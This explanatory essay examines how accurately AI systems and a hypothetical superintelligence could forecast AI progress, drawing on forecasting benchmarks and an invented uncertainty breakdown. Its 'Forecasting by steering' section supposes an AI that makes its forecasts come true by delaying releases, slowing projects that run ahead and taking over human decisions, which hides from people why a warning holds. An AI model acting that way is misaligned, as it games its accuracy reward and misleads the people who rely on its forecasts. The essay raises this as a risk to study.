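Alexander asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute whether they could fix this by telling an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress. They said the AI raises all its estimates about AI without working out what those views imply. Someone who held those views would lower some estimates, such as the chance that today's hardest tests will still be unsolved in two years.

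AI models also differ in their forecasts of AI progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked leading models to forecast AI scores on several tests. Their forecasts differed most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. GPT-5.4 gave the highest forecast, with scores rising from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027, or from 64.7% to 82% if the AI could use tools. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they cannot all be right, so a better forecaster could avoid at least some of the error.

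### Conditional, causal and distant questions

People who make decisions about AI often need conditional forecasts, such as how fast AI will improve if governments limit the size of training runs. When the institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Its researchers think AI is still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters, but expect it to improve gradually.

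Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. For example, governments might limit training runs only after AI had started to improve alarmingly fast. AI would then tend to improve faster in futures with limits than in futures without them, even if the limits slowed it down. Forecasting the effect of the limits requires comparing futures that are otherwise alike. One approach is to make a separate forecast for every combination of the other important facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which an AI could work through but a person could not. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he doesn't know of any study of how well it works.

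Such a study is hard because history happens only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) therefore uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and answer questions about later turns. The researchers then continue the game and score the answers. To test a causal forecast, they reload the saved game, change one thing, and continue from there.

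Nine AI models had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 on questions 210 turns ahead. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than their distant forecasts. The models were also overconfident about how much money each civilization would have. Lee and colleagues cite a companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), in which the forecasts gave each result a 10% chance of falling below a certain level, but about half of the most distant results did. Overconfidence can be reduced, so these scores are weak evidence of how predictable the game is.

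The causal tests are only demonstrations so far. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 when the researchers had turned one of the game's civilizations into a republic. The conditional wording alone does not explain the difference, because the model scored 0.165 on questions with that wording when nothing in the game had changed.

Lee and colleagues also suggest replaying the same Freeciv position many times with different random numbers. If a city falls in 700 out of 1,000 replays, its true chance of falling is about 70%. Researchers could then measure irreducible uncertainty directly, which is impossible for real events. However, the game's computer players follow fixed rules, so a forecaster who predicts them well may do worse at predicting people who adapt.

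Distant forecasts are hard to study because few researchers want to wait decades for the results. Old forecasts are of limited help. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many were too vague to score, few gave probabilities, and most could not be compared with a simple rule. *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes training AI only on text from before a certain date and testing it on what happened next. For example, a model trained only on text up to 2019 could forecast events up to 2024.

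In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This does not yet measure how far ahead the model can forecast, because a description may be surprising for containing an unfamiliar name rather than for describing an unlikely event. Some later text had also slipped into the training data, so the model had learned about the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by testing models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025.

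Models with more recent cut-off dates would be better for testing forecasts of AI progress. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series of models, one for each month from 2013 to 2024, each trained only on text available at the time. Researchers could ask the model from January 2020 how well AI would do on mathematics tests in 2025, and check whether larger models gave better answers. These models are small by current standards, so their failures would be weak evidence about what a superintelligence could have foreseen.

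### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Forecasts of AI experiments are quicker to score, and some AI systems already make them well. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two competing ideas from research papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, had done better on a set of tests. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it read related papers from before June 2024. On 1,585 pairs that each included at least one newer idea, it chose the winner 77% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models did no better than guessing, even when they could read the same papers.

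The researchers also compared the system with human experts on 45 pairs about language models. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority was right on 22, about as many as guessing would get. The system was right on 29. The most accurate experts on each topic, picked in hindsight, were right on 27, so the system's lead over the best people is small. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgement.

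A system could score well on published ideas by learning patterns in published papers, such as new methods usually beating old ones, but Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea won. They also tested it on 33 unpublished ideas, each compared with an existing method, and it was right about 21. A coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this result is encouraging but weak. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained for a similar task matched or beat much larger models without that training.

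*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether a forecaster gains more from thinking harder or from seeing more data. It used the records of 2,653 experiments, which would take almost 20 years to run on one high-end AI chip. In one test, AI models ranked 160 possible changes to a small language model's training by how much each would help. The researchers scored the rankings by their correlation with the real results, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 no relation.

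| What the forecaster had | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Little reasoning, no records | 0.609 |
| Maximum reasoning, no records | 0.648 |
| Little reasoning, records of 320 earlier experiments | 0.892 |

The records also helped more than switching to a better model. Across 13 models, the weakest with the records (0.638) beat the strongest without them (0.621). Better models made better use of the records, and the best reached 0.896. But a superintelligence without access to companies' experiments might still forecast their results less well than a much weaker system inside one of the companies.

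Records from one project are less useful for predicting results in another. When Wang and colleagues gave a model only the records of other training projects, its average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Such records can also mislead a forecaster who doesn't understand them. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, a training technique, would improve Nanochat because similar changes had improved other systems. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A language model without any records predicted almost exactly how much worse it would be.

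Both studies concern ideas that people had already written down, and Wang and colleagues tested mostly small changes to small models. Predicting which of 160 changes will help is useful for planning research, but it does not show when AI will reach a major milestone.

### Five parts of the uncertainty about a date

We can divide the uncertainty about when AI will reach a milestone into five parts: unpublished facts, how methods scale, human decisions, undiscovered ideas, and chance. More intelligence, data or computing would reduce some of these much more than others.

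Access is the best way to learn unpublished facts. In early September 2026, OpenAI's staff knew how good their new model was at mathematics, but even an excellent outside forecaster did not. An intelligent forecaster can partly make up for a lack of access, for example by estimating a company's computing capacity from its electricity contracts. AI forecasters already have more data than most people. Mantic, a British company, gives its AI forecaster paywalled specialist data, according to Hindustan Times.

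Some useful facts are public but little known. The superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that forecasters do not all work from the same information. Some may never have seen Demis Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems. A superintelligence could read every such remark, though it would still have to judge whether the speaker was exaggerating.

A superintelligence could learn a great deal about how AI methods scale, because that is a question about nature. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of AI methods, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computers get 1.5 times cheaper, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and methods become 3 times more efficient, which multiplies to 11.25. They also cite an estimate that methods become 6 times more efficient each year, which would double the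 total to 22.5. A milestone that needs a fixed amount of effective compute and is five years away at the slower rate would be just under four years away at the faster one.

It is even less certain what AI will be able to do with a given amount of effective compute. More computing power would allow more experiments, and a more intelligent researcher might find a theory that explains the results. A superintelligence with more computing power might therefore remove most of this uncertainty.

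Human decisions are harder to foresee, because many of them have not been made yet. A forecaster with access to a government's documents could discover a secret decision to restrict AI research, but could not look up a decision that depends on an election in three years. Greater intelligence might make predictions of such decisions somewhat more accurate, but nobody knows by how much. A forecaster could instead predict what would follow from each possible decision, but somebody else would then have to judge which decision is likely.

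Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts, such as a completely new design for AI systems. To describe such a design in advance, a superintelligence would have to think of it first. More computing power would let it search for one faster.

The date of a milestone may not depend much on any one idea, though. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in efficiency to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into a single scale of AI ability. Every model that raised the record on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A trend line could not have described that change, but a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have been only slightly too low. This is one case over a short period, and the next idea could matter more.

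The last part is chance, such as a fire at a chip factory or a lucky guess by a researcher. No forecaster can remove it, but it matters less for milestones that many laboratories could reach by different routes.

### An invented example

The table gives each part a standard deviation, which measures how many years that part would typically move a forecast away from the true date. The figures are invented to show how the parts combine.

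| Part | People | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished facts | 1 | 0 |
| How methods scale | 2 | 0 |
| Human decisions | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ideas not yet found | 2 | 1 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five together | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The total is less than the sum of the parts because independent errors partly cancel out. To combine them, we square each one, add the squares and take the square root. For people, this gives

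√(1² + 2² + 1.5² + 2² + 0.5²) = √11.5 ≈ 3.4.

The superintelligence in this example knows every unpublished fact, understands exactly how methods scale, and has halved the uncertainty about new ideas. Its total is

√(1.5² + 1² + 0.5²) = √3.5 ≈ 1.9.

A range with a 95% chance of containing the date would shrink from about 13 years to about 7, which is still wide. Almost two-thirds of the remaining variance comes from human decisions, which the superintelligence predicts no better than people do.

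People's total depends mostly on its largest parts, so learning every unpublished fact but nothing else would lower it only from 3.4 to 3.2. But unpublished facts might be the largest part for a milestone a few months away, because the system that will reach it may already exist.

The calculation also assumes the parts are independent. If disappointing results from larger models also made new ideas harder to find, the two errors would add up instead of partly cancelling out. In the extreme case where they always moved together, the total for people would be 4.4.

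### Whether almost nothing would stay uncertain

Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may have almost no irreducible uncertainty. His argument relies on an imaginary "supergenius" who would know whether scaling laws will continue to hold, and whether cheap AI labour would replace human workers or make them more productive.

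Most of the limits on superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues list do not make AI progress less predictable. Some, such as the time it takes to build things and run experiments, only slow it down. These delays can make forecasting easier, because if an AI system needs a factory that takes three years to build, nobody will have the system next year. Limits on computation matter less than they may seem to, because many apply only to the worst cases, and approximate answers are often good enough.

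Other limits do affect what a forecaster can know. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can simulate systems such as economies and societies precisely enough. They also think it is hard to predict whether AI will speed up research faster than research gets harder, because a breakthrough can change the balance, as it can change ε in the growth equations.

How much uncertainty these limits leave depends on the question. Suppose the superintelligence in the example forecasts the date of a milestone as a normal distribution centered on the start of 2040, with a standard deviation of 1.9 years. It would give a 99.6% chance that AI reaches the milestone by the start of 2045 and expect a Brier score of about 0.004. For the start of 2041, it would give a 70% chance and expect a score of 0.21, close to the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50%.

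Alexander may well be right about a question with a distant deadline, if the answer follows from how AI and the economy work. His suggestion is much less plausible for exact dates. It also fails for a distant deadline if the central estimate falls near that deadline, or if people could still decide to stop AI development.

### Forecasting by steering

A system that runs AI research can also make its forecasts more accurate by choosing when things happen, most easily by delaying them. For example, if it expects to finish a new model in 8 to 14 months, it can promise the model in 14 months and hold it back if it is ready early. The forecast will then be exactly right, but the model could be released up to six months later than necessary.

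A less wasteful method is to keep some computers in reserve. Suppose the system expects a project to need 100 units of computing and plans to use 10 units a day. At the end of day 5, after using 50 units, it discovers that the remaining work needs 100 units instead of 50. It can still finish on day 10 by using 20 units a day, provided the extra computers are available and the work can be divided among them.

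In the example with five parts, a superintelligence that made all the decisions people now make would remove the uncertainty about human decisions, reducing the total uncertainty from 1.9 years to 1.1. It could reduce the rest by speeding up work that fell behind. But it could not schedule when it would have a new idea, or shorten an experiment that had to run for a year. If rivals were also doing research, it could not stop them from reaching the milestone first.

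Steering requires good causal forecasts, because the system has to know what extra computers would do for a project before it moves them there. AI systems still seem to be weaker at this kind of question. But a system that runs the research could practise by trying different plans on small projects and comparing the results.

A superintelligence's forecast of AI progress might be accurate because the system controls that progress rather than because it can foresee it. If the system says that AI will not be able to design dangerous viruses before 2035, people who want a warning need to know whether this is because the problem is hard or because the system plans not to work on it. In the second case, the forecast would fail if the system changed its plans or someone else took up the work. Rewarding the system for accuracy would also give it a reason to slow down any project that was running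 ahead of its forecast.

### How people could check a better forecaster

People can score a forecaster that knows far more than they do, just as someone who knows no meteorology can compare rain forecasts with how often it rains. If publishing a forecast would change the outcome, the forecaster can give it to a trusted third party to open later. Forecasts of major milestones pose a harder problem because they are few and take years to score.

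Short-term forecasts could provide a track record much sooner. A superintelligence could predict the results of a thousand AI experiments this month, and people could run a random sample of them to check. The test questions need to resemble the ones people care about, because the mistaken 5% forecast in summer 2026 came from forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. Predicting small experiments well would be good evidence that a superintelligence can forecast how methods scale, but poor evidence that it can forecast elections or new ideas.

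People can also look for contradictions between forecasts, as Lee and colleagues propose for Freeciv. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some level by 2030. It also gives a 50% chance of a treaty limiting AI research, and says that the chance of reaching the level is 20% with the treaty and 80% without it. The last three figures imply

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%,

so at least one of the four is wrong. Anyone can find this mistake without knowing anything about AI. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong about everything.

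An accurate forecast can be useful even if nobody can follow the reasons for it. Wen and colleagues describe their system as a black box. It was 77% accurate when trained to give only the answer, but 48% accurate when trained to write out its reasoning first. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was poor. If a laboratory had 100 pairs of ideas like those in the test and could test only one from each pair, the unexplained answers would help it pick the better idea about 77 times, compared with about 50 by chance.

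For larger decisions, people usually need more than a probability. A government that hears AI will probably be able to run cyberattacks on power stations by 2029 can start protecting them without understanding the forecast, but if it wants to delay the ability, it needs to know what would delay it. Conditional forecasts could help, because the government could ask how each policy would change the probability and choose between policies without following the reasoning. But it would have to trust the forecaster even more, because nobody could ever check the forecasts for the policies it rejected.

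Today's AI forecasters can explain their forecasts in words, which Hindustan Times calls useful for persuading decision-makers. But a persuasive explanation may leave out what actually produced the forecast, and people who know much less than the forecaster may not notice.

The forecaster could instead name a result that people can check now and would not otherwise expect. Suppose it predicts rapid progress because a training method works much better than anyone believes. It could say what score a small model will reach after a week of training with that method. If researchers train the model and get that score, they have a reason to take the forecast more seriously, even if they cannot follow the argument from that result to the predicted date.
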